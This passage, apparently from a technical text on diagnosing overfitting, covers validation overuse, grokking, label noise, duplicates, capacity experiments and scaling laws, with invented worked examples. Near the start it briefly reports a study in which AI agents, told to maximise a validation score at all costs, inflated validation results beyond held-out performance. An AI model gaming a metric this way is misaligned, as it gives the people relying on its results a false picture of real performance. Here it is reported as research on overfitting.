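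One explanation for such small effects is that people choose from relatively few strategies. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard bound. If the search can end in at most $M$ different models, fixed before anyone looks at the $n$ validation examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ no model's measured error is off by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

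With 1,000 photographs and $\delta=0.05$, this is 6.2 points for 50 models and only 9.4 points for a million. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents search for good models on eight datasets. A fresh agent without the validation set could usually reproduce most of the performance from a 32-token description. Other agents could access the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation results were more than 10% better than their held-out results.

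A tiny validation set can fail even without such instructions. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent tried to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could check its methods on only six models. Over 34 attempts, its validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while its error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

A setting can have an inflated validation score and still be a good choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines "overtuning" as choosing a final setting with a higher test error than an earlier one that was the best on validation data at the time. Among runs where tuning noticeably improved test performance at some point, about 60% had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first or default setting.

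### What a fresh test set shows

A new test set reveals adaptive overfitting only if it has the same distribution as the old one, equally good labels and no copies of training images. These conditions are hard to meet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

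A single network's accuracy could have fallen because the old test set was overused or because the new images were harder, so Recht and colleagues compared many networks from about a decade of research. The later networks had a larger lead on the new test set than on the old one. If researchers had overfitted the old test set, the later networks should have lost much of that lead. The best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older method's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, so the difference between them rose from 12.8 to 22.4 points.

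Much of the ImageNet drop came from the way Recht and colleagues had selected the new images. They matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who accepted the label, estimated from about ten people per image. The new images came from a pool with many poorer ones, so a high share among them was more often due to chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, asked 40 people about each image and found that, on average, 85.2% accepted the label for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

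Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, avoids this problem by randomly splitting one test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part while they work, and the private part decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 competitions and found that any overfitting to the public part typically raised scores by less than one point of accuracy. The few exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test examples and one whose test data came from seven people. For the wardens, adaptive overfitting is therefore a much smaller worry for overall accuracy than for accuracy on wildcats, because their validation set contains only five wildcats.

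### Grokking

In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a large gap between training and validation accuracy eventually closes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay as the number of epochs between reaching 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy.

In the best-known example, from Power and colleagues, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible equations. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then fell, so anyone who stopped training when it first rose would have diagnosed ordinary overfitting.

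The amount of training data strongly affects the delay. For one operation, when the training set contained 25% to 30% of all equations, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. A model trained on 25% of the equations would therefore take five to eight times as long to generalise as one trained on 30%. For some operations, the model never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the equations.

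Grokking differs from overfitting in that validation accuracy later rises while training accuracy stays near 100%, but this rise can't be seen in advance. Researchers have found measurements inside networks that change while the network appears to have stopped improving. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers typically derive these measurements from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measurements therefore help explain a success after the fact, but are of little use for deciding whether to keep training.

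Waiting is rarely the only option. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that grokking occurs in a linear model trained with weight decay, and that suitable settings can remove the delay. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. A large gap on the wardens' photographs is therefore a poor reason to train a thousand times longer, when retuning the weight decay and learning rate takes less compute.

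### Losing generalisation after very long training

A network that has learned to generalise can lose the ability if training continues. Its test accuracy falls while its training accuracy remains near 100%. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this "anti-grokking" in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, and *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) had described it earlier. Anti-grokking happens without any change to the data, unlike "ungrokking", in which a network loses its generalisation after retraining on a smaller dataset.

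A small transformer for modular addition had an average test accuracy of 40% before grokking, 97% during it and 68% afterwards, while its training accuracy stayed at 100%. Prakash and Martin also trained a network on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps without weight decay. It ended with 99.2% training accuracy and 50.33% test accuracy. They had multiplied the initial weights by eight to encourage grokking, so this isn't a typical training run.

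The timing of the drop in test accuracy distinguishes anti-grokking from fitting wrong labels. When a network fits wrong labels, test accuracy usually starts to fall while training accuracy is still rising, whereas in anti-grokking it starts to fall long after the network has fitted the training set.

Somebody who downloads a finished network has no such history, so Prakash and Martin propose a sign that requires only the weights. They shuffle all the entries of a layer's weight matrix $W$, which has $N$ rows and $M\le N$ columns, and compute the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W/N$. These measure how strongly the shuffled matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If the entries behave like independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, practically all the eigenvalues should lie below

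$$\lambda_+=\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2.$$

For the first layer of the MNIST network, with 784 inputs and 200 units, this limit is about $2.3\sigma^2$. Prakash and Martin call any eigenvalue clearly above the limit a "Correlation Trap". The layer had no traps before or during grokking and an average of 7.5 after the collapse. With weight decay, it had two traps, and test accuracy fell much less.

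The name is somewhat misleading. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so apart from chance, the number of traps can depend only on how the values are distributed. For example, a few very large weights would produce traps. Prakash and Martin argue that the explanation isn't that simple. When they set the largest weights to zero, one for each trap, the number of traps fell only from about 38 to 23. But this could also mean that more than 38 weights were unusually large.

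They also trained the collapsed MNIST network for another 3,000 epochs while removing the traps. Test accuracy rose to 64.46%, compared with 58.92% when they edited the largest weights instead and 50.75% with ordinary training. The traps therefore have some connection to the damage, but removing them repaired only part of it.

Not every trap is harmful. Removing some had no effect on test error, and removing others increased it. Prakash and Martin also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but they haven't tested whether those traps affect performance on new data.

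## Experiments that separate data faults from excess capacity

Suppose the wardens have ruled out failed optimisation, new cameras, shortcuts and an overused validation set, but their network still does much better on its training photographs than on new ones. They can change one thing at a time, retrain, and see which change removes the problem.

Every version of the network should get the same number of weight updates and be tested on the same photographs, with checked labels and no copies of training photographs. If the wardens delete half the training set, an epoch has half as many steps, so a comparison after 20 epochs would change the training time along with the data. The versions should be compared on test error, both overall and for each species, rather than on the gap between training and test error, because correcting or deleting training labels changes the training error too.

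### What each cause predicts

The table gives the expected result of each test if a single cause is responsible and any wrong labels are random. "Error" means error on new data, measured against the true classes. Most entries are deductions from how each fault works, not results of direct tests.

| Test | Wrong labels | Rare classes | Duplicates in the training set | Excess capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
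| Widen the network, train to the end | Error peaks near the interpolation threshold, then falls | Recall on rare classes stays low | Harm is greatest when the network can just memorise the copies | Error rises, and a narrower network does better |
| Train for longer | Error rises as the network fits the wrong labels | Rare recall drops, recovers, then levels off | Loss on the copies nears zero early | Error rises even with correct labels |
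| Add data of the same kind | Error falls, except near the threshold | Rare recall depends on the number of rare examples | Only distinct new records help | Error falls in every class |
| Relabel a random subset | Error falls as the share of corrected labels grows | No change | No change | No change |
| Remove duplicates, or as many random records | No change, or slightly higher error | No change, or slightly higher error | Lower error, or higher error | No change, or slightly higher error |
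| Rebalance at equal total size | Little change | Rare recall rises a lot | Little change | Errors remain in every class |
| Add known noise | Error rises further | Rare recall falls first | Noise shared by all copies of a record does extra harm | A narrower network loses less |
| Let several seeds vote | Removes errors that vary between runs | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain if the runs often disagree |

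### Changing the network or the amount of data

A narrower network, earlier stopping or stronger weight decay can lower held-out error both when the network is too flexible for correctly labelled data and when it is fitting wrong labels that a less flexible network would ignore. An improvement therefore shows that capacity contributes to the failure, but it doesn't rule out wrong labels.

The wardens should try at least four or five widths, because with double descent, two networks on opposite sides of a peak can have the same error. They should also vary the regularisation. In experiments on arithmetic with wrong answers, Liu and Lu found settings in which test accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall with model size, and in which choosing the right regularisation strength could help more than enlarging the network.

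If error hardly changes over a wide range of model sizes, capacity is probably not the main problem. Klamt, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction*, studied models that predict whether a PROTAC, a molecule designed to make cells break down a chosen protein, will work. A simple baseline had an AUC of 0.90 on a random split but only 0.67 on proteins absent from the training set. When they varied the size of the network used to describe proteins from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the AUC on absent proteins stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. Klamt and colleagues attribute most of the gap to laboratories measuring the same thing differently, which amounts to label noise.

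The plateau doesn't prove this, because every model would also struggle if the new proteins were unlike the old ones. Much of the gap between 0.90 and 0.67 also comes from how the scores were calculated, rather than from poor generalisation. The 0.90 pools all the molecules, whereas the 0.67 is an average over proteins. Averaged over proteins, the random split gives 0.755, which reduces the gap to 0.087. Klamt and colleagues put the effect of differences between laboratories at up to 0.124, which is more than that gap.

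The wardens can vary the sample size without collecting more photographs by training on random subsets of 2,500 and 5,000 and comparing the results with those from all 10,000. The subsets contain about 12 and 25 wildcats, compared with 50 in the full set. If wildcat recall is still rising steeply between 25 and 50 wildcats while deer recall has levelled off, more wildcat photographs would probably help and more deer photographs would not. If the error levels off for every species, the remaining mistakes may come from systematic labelling errors, which the same volunteers would repeat in any new data.

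### Relabelling, removing and rebalancing

Relabelling a random subset of the training photographs, rather than only suspicious ones, gives an unbiased estimate of the noise rate. If an expert finds 60 wrong labels among 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, the noise rate is about 6%, with a 95% interval from 4.5% to 7.5%.

Correcting those 60 labels barely changes the training set, though. The noise rate across all 10,000 photographs falls from 6% to 5.4%, and even if each percentage point of noise adds a full percentage point of error, a test on 1,000 photographs can't reliably detect an improvement of 0.6 points. Training one network on the 1,000 relabelled photographs with their old labels and another on the same photographs with their new ones is a more sensitive test, because the noise falls from 6% to zero. However, the result applies to a much smaller training set, which any given network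 fits more easily.

Testing whether duplicates harm the network takes two comparisons. Suppose the only copies are the 400 frames of the sleeping fox. Deleting 399 of them leaves 9,601 different photographs. Deleting 399 photographs at random also leaves 9,601, but only about 9,200 of these are different. If the network does better after the first deletion than after the second, the copies were less useful than other photographs. To conclude that they were harmful, the wardens also need to see the network do better without them than with the full training set. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that repetition raised the test loss by at most 4.2% in their language-model experiments, so the wardens may need many runs to see any harm.

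With only 50 wildcat photographs, it is hard to test the effect of rebalancing while keeping the total size fixed. Without duplicates, the largest balanced set has 250 photographs, 50 of each species. A set of 250 in the original proportions would have 125 deer, 65 foxes, 38 badgers, 21 domestic cats and one wildcat. The balanced set will almost certainly give better wildcat recall, but it also has 50 times as many wildcats, so the improvement could come from the balance between species or simply from having more wildcat photographs.

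The wardens can tell whether the problem is imbalance or too few wildcats by comparing a network trained on the balanced set of 250 photographs with one trained on all 10,000, because both sets contain the same 50 wildcats. They should first adjust the networks' thresholds so that both mistake the same number of other animals for wildcats. Otherwise the balanced network may have higher recall only because it predicts "wildcat" more readily. If it still recognises more new wildcats after this adjustment, the large number of other animals was doing harm. If it doesn't, the wardens mainly need more photographs of wildcats.

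Collecting more examples of a rare class can also increase the share of its labels that are correct. In the earlier table with a 1% minority and 1% of labels flipped, half the records labelled as minority were wrong. With equal classes and the same flip rate, only 1% would be wrong. Some of the benefit of rebalancing may therefore come from more accurate labels.

### Adding noise and repeating runs

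The wardens can also make the labels worse on purpose. If a share $q$ of the labels is already wrong and they replace a further random share $r$ with other classes, symmetric noise rises to

$$q'=q+r\left(1-\frac{qK}{K-1}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The last factor allows for labels that were already wrong, some of which become right by chance. Training at several values of $r$ gives a dose-response curve, which shows how much each extra point of noise costs.

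A straight curve doesn't show how much noise the data had at the start. If each added percentage point of noise raises error by 0.6 points, clean data and data with 6% wrong labels give lines with nearly the same slope. The wardens still need the relabelled sample to estimate the original rate. They can then multiply that rate by the slope to predict how much correcting all the labels would reduce error, as long as the original mistakes are as random as the added ones.

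Every setting needs several runs with different random seeds. Klamt and colleagues searched 2,000 configurations, each with one seed, and the best had an AUC of 0.764. When they retrained that configuration with five seeds, the average AUC was 0.603, below the simple baseline. Much of the best score among so many single runs is due to luck.

The wardens can also combine the predictions of networks trained from different seeds by majority vote on each photograph. Voting removes mistakes that depend on the starting weights or the order of the examples, so it helps most when the networks often disagree. It doesn't remove mistakes that all the networks learned from the same wrong labels, which is why Nikolaou trains on separate halves of the data.

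### Cleaning the data also moves the threshold

Tests that change the data also change how easily the network can fit it, which is the main difficulty with all of them. Suppose, as before, that the wardens' network has an effective complexity of 8,000, so it can almost fit 8,000 photographs but not all 10,000. If the wardens delete 2,000 photographs with suspicious labels, the training set shrinks to 8,000. The remaining labels are also easier to fit, so the effective complexity rises above 8,000. The network can now fit its training set and may have moved closer to the peak in test error, so its test error could rise even though the labels are better. A network that starts near the peak could instead move past it, which would exaggerate the benefit of cleaning.

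Nakkiran and colleagues show this most simply with a model that trains only its last layer, on fixed random features. On Fashion-MNIST, its test error peaked when the number of training examples equalled the number of features. With 1,000 features, cutting the training set from 1,500 examples to 1,000 would put the model at this peak, whichever 500 examples were deleted.

The remedy is to train four versions, combining the original or cleaned data with a smaller or larger network. Let $e$ be the test error. Cleaning reduces it by

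$$e_{\text{original, small}}-e_{\text{cleaned, small}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e_{\text{original, large}}-e_{\text{cleaned, large}}.$$

The larger network should be well past the threshold on both datasets. The wardens can check this by seeing whether it fits all the labels long before training ends. If it is, cleaning doesn't move it across the peak, so a large improvement must come mostly from the cleaner labels. If cleaning lowers the smaller network's error by 4 points and the larger one's by only half a point, most of the smaller network's improvement probably came from moving it away from the peak.

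Relabelling is better than deleting for this purpose because it keeps the number of photographs the same. If the wardens have to delete some, they should add a third dataset with the same number removed at random.

Varying several factors together can also expose false improvements. Klamt and colleagues first found a gain of 0.042 AUC from one technique. When they also varied a second technique, retraining with a few examples from the new protein, the gain shrank to the level of random variation between seeds.

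### A worked diagnosis with invented numbers

An invented museum sorts photographs of beetles into ten classes. Its network has an error of 15% on 10,000 validation photographs, and an expert's check of a random sample suggests that 6% of the validation labels are wrong. If those mistakes are symmetric and independent of the network's, the formula for noisy validation labels gives a true error of

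$$\frac{0.15-0.06}{1-0.06\times10/9}\approx0.096,$$

or 9.6%. The museum then tries a network twice as wide and, separately, corrects the training labels, of which 6% also turn out to be wrong. The table shows the true errors, with the measured ones in brackets.

| | Original training labels | Corrected training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original width | 9.6% (15.0%) | 6.0% (11.6%) |
| Twice the width | 9.5% (14.9%) | not yet trained |

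The wrong training labels account for a substantial part of the error. Correcting them removed 3.6 points, or about 340 validation photographs, far more than chance would produce. If the museum tolerates an error of 7%, the overfitting is data-caused in the sense defined at the start, because repairing the data was enough. Doubling the width was not enough, as it lowered the error by only 0.1 points, or about ten photographs. If there are 400 photographs that only one of the two networks gets right, the standard error of that difference is 20 photographs, so doubling the width may not have improved the network.

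The comparison changes little if the validation noise rate is slightly above or below 6%. The original network's true error would be 10.6% at a noise rate of 5% and 8.7% at 7%. Correcting the labels lowers the error by 3.6 to 3.7 points in both cases, because a mistake in the noise rate affects both networks almost equally.

The results don't show that the original network has the right capacity. If it is too large, the remedy is a smaller network or earlier stopping, and the museum has tried neither. The similar results at the two widths could mean that width doesn't matter, or that the two networks are on opposite sides of a peak. The results also don't explain the remaining 6%, which could come from rare species, duplicates, excess capacity or photographs that nobody could identify.

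If the missing network has an error of 5.9%, correcting the labels lowers the error by 3.6 points at both widths, and the benefit is unlikely to come from crossing the threshold. If its error is 4.5%, the extra width helps, but only with correct labels. If its error is 7.5%, the extra width raises the error when the labels are correct, and the museum should try a narrower network next.

The museum can also put random mistakes into 6% of the corrected labels and retrain the original network. If the error returns to about 9.6%, random mistakes are enough to explain the original error. If it rises only to 7%, the original mistakes must have done more harm than random ones, perhaps because staff kept confusing the same two species. In that case the validation labels may contain the same confusion. The formula would then no longer apply, and correct predictions for those species could be counted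 as errors. The museum would have to correct the validation labels before trusting any of the error rates.

### Looking for memorised noise in the gradients

Training many networks is expensive, so it would be useful to recognise the cause from a single run. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, look for wrong labels in the gradients of the network's last layer. For a training example with predicted probabilities $p_i$, recorded label $\tilde y_i$ and last-layer inputs $z_i$, the gradient is

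$$g_i=(p_i-e_{\tilde y_i})\otimes z_i,$$

which multiplies the error in each class's probability by each input. ($e_{\tilde y_i}$ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere.) With ten classes and 512 inputs plus a constant, each example's gradient has 5,130 numbers.

They subtract the average gradient and split the remaining variation between examples into independent directions. If direction $k$ has a share $s_k$ of the variation, the effective rank is

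$$\exp\left(-\sum_k s_k\ln s_k\right).$$

The effective rank equals 10 if the variation is spread evenly over ten directions. If 90% is in one direction and 10% in another, it is about 1.4. Adding variation in a direction raises the effective rank if that direction's share of the total is below one divided by the current effective rank.

When the network moves from learning shared patterns to memorising wrong labels, the variation in its gradients spreads over many weaker directions. The effective rank therefore rises during memorisation and falls once the network has fitted those labels. Bathula and Joshi call the rise "Fisher Rank Inflation", after the Fisher matrix, which is built from similar gradients.

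The experiment trained a ResNet18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with different amounts of label noise. The last row uses CIFAR-10N, which has real labeling mistakes by crowd workers.

| Wrong training labels | Peak effective rank |
|---|---|
| none | 28.9 |
| 20%, symmetric | 62.7 |
| 40%, symmetric | 79.0 |
| 60%, symmetric | 97.1 |
| about 40%, human | 59.4 |

The peak rises steadily with symmetric noise, but using it to measure the human noise would greatly underestimate it. In the symmetric results, a peak of 59.4 corresponds to about 18% wrong labels, less than half the real figure for the human labels. A likely reason is that people repeat the same mistakes. If people who mislabel a cat usually call it a dog, the wrong labels push in similar directions and spread the variation less than random mistakes would.

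Bathula and Joshi also measured how much the effective rank fell when they left out each example's gradient. With 50% symmetric noise, 95% of the 100 examples with the largest effect had wrong labels. With human noise the figure was 94%, although only 40% of labels were wrong overall. In a Vision Transformer, a network that splits each image into patches, it was 69%. However, the ordinary loss was better at finding wrong labels. In one run with a small convolutional network, the loss had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the effect on rank.

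The measure would be more useful if it could distinguish wrong labels from rare correct ones. In a test of this, memorised wrong labels made up 96% of the 100 examples with the largest effect, while correctly labelled images with a high loss made up less than 1%. But the test doesn't compare memorised wrong labels with memorised rare images, because images with a high loss are ones the network hasn't fitted yet. A rare image that the network had already memorised, such as a black fox, would have a low loss and be grouped with the ordinary correct images.

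In the runs with symmetric noise, the effective rank started to rise about 28 to 43 epochs before test accuracy had dropped by 3 points. Bathula and Joshi defined the start of the rise as the point at which the rank had made a fifth of its eventual increase, so it can't be identified until the run is over. In the Vision Transformer, the rise began anywhere from 22 epochs before the drop to 7 epochs after it, depending on the thresholds.

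A high peak in a single run is also hard to interpret without a clean run for comparison, and someone who suspects their labels usually has no clean dataset. Bathula and Joshi didn't vary the network's width, the class sizes or the number of duplicates, so they don't show how excess capacity or other data faults would affect the peak. This measure could easily miss duplicates. If all 400 frames of the sleeping fox have the same wrong label, their gradients point in nearly the same direction and might hardly raise the effective rank.

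### Looking for the cause in a scaling law

A formula fitted to many runs might separate the causes better than one run can. As mentioned earlier, Bryant and Liu model validation loss with one term each for too little capacity, too little training and overfitting. In full, their law is

$$L=E+(L_0-E)\frac{h}{1+h},\qquad h=aN^{-\alpha}+bT^{-\beta}+cN^{\gamma}D^{-\delta}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of distinct training examples and $T$ the number of examples seen, counting repeats. $E$ is the lowest possible loss and $L_0$ the loss of a model that gives every class the same probability. The fraction $h/(1+h)$ keeps the predicted loss between $E$ and $L_0$.

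More parameters shrink the first term and enlarge the last, so for a given dataset there is a best size,

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\alpha a D^{\delta}}{\gamma c}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}.$$

Bryant and Liu fitted the law to four sets of their own experiments, on digits, photographs, fluid flow and short stories, and to five published sets of language-model runs. They then used it to predict the results of runs with more computation or data than those used for the fit. In 16 of 18 tests, their law had a smaller error than the five other laws they compared it with.

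The next table applies their fitted constants to ResNets on CIFAR-100 after training on 5 million images (counting repeats). The three middle columns add up to $h$.

| Parameters | Distinct images | Too little capacity | Too little training | Overfitting | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50,000 | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.97 |
| 7.5 million | 50,000 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.062 | 0.87 |
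| 1 million | 2,000 | 0.058 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 7.5 million | 2,000 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

With 2,000 images, nearly all of $h$ comes from the overfitting term. In these experiments, a large overfitting term mostly means too little data, because the term hardly depends on the size of the network. The fitted exponents are $\gamma=0.107$ for the number of parameters and $\delta=1.223$ for the number of images. Halving the term would take either about 1.8 times as many images or a network about 650 times smaller. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval for $\gamma$, the network would have to be about 110 times smaller.

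The other three sets of experiments gave similar results, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.11. But in the published language-model runs that repeated their data, $\gamma$ was 0.79 and $\delta$ was 0.85, so model size mattered almost as much as the amount of data. The exponents need to be measured for each kind of network and dataset.

When the law was fitted to the CIFAR-100 results without its overfitting term, the typical error in the logarithm of the loss rose from 0.062 to 0.535. This is weaker evidence for a capacity effect than it seems, because no other term depends on the number of training images, $D$. Without the overfitting term, the law predicts the same loss for 500 images as for 50,000.

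If every run passes through its data only once, $T$ equals $D$, so the law can't easily distinguish too little training from overfitting. In the fit to one well-known set of single-pass language models, the overfitting term made up 64% of $h$ at the centre of the data. But the interval for $\gamma$ ran from 0 to 2.5, so we can't tell from the fit whether larger models overfitted more.

The law also does not account for any harm from training past the point of lowest validation loss. It is smooth and has no peak at the interpolation threshold, where the museum or the wardens would most need help.

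Bryant and Liu also didn't vary label noise, and they say that each fit holds only for one training distribution and one way of training. If noise doubled the constant $c$, for example, 50,000 noisy images would have the same overfitting term as about 28,000 clean ones. The wardens couldn't distinguish these cases with a single fit, but they could by fitting the law once with the original labels and once with corrected ones, using the same validation set, and seeing which constants change. This would extend the two-by-two design to many sizes of network and dataset. At a small scale it needn't take much compute, since Bryant and Liu's CIFAR-100 experiments took about 14 GPU-hours for 25 long runs with five end points each.
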